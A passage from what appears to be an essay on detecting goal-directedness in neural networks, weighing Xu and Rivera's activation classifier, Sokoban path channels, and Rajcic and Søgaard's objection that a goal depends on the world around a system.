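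The result therefore doesn't apply to the method Rajcic and Søgaard were criticising, which comes from *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024). In their language model experiments, Xu and Rivera trained copies of one model further on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on a single random token in each text. A classifier using the copies' activations could tell the two kinds apart, even when the copies it was tested on had trained on a different set of problems.

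However, all these copies started from the same model, so they probably kept much of its internal layout. The classifier also detected how sparse the feedback had been, which is not the same as detecting a goal. Xu and Rivera use sparse feedback as a proxy for goal-directedness because doing well on sparse rewards tends to take foresight.

The process view allows agents to be built differently, so it doesn't need a detector that works on every network. But separate training runs can produce similar networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of path channels and path-growing weights in four more Sokoban networks.

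Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is harder to answer by examining a system's internals. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. They argue that its goal could still be cheese because a goal depends partly on the world around the system. The same question applies to the channels that tracked the cheese in the maze network. An intervention can establish that these channels steer the network. Whether they represent cheese, or a patch of a certain colour that has always been cheese, depends on what else the network would respond to and what it encountered in training.
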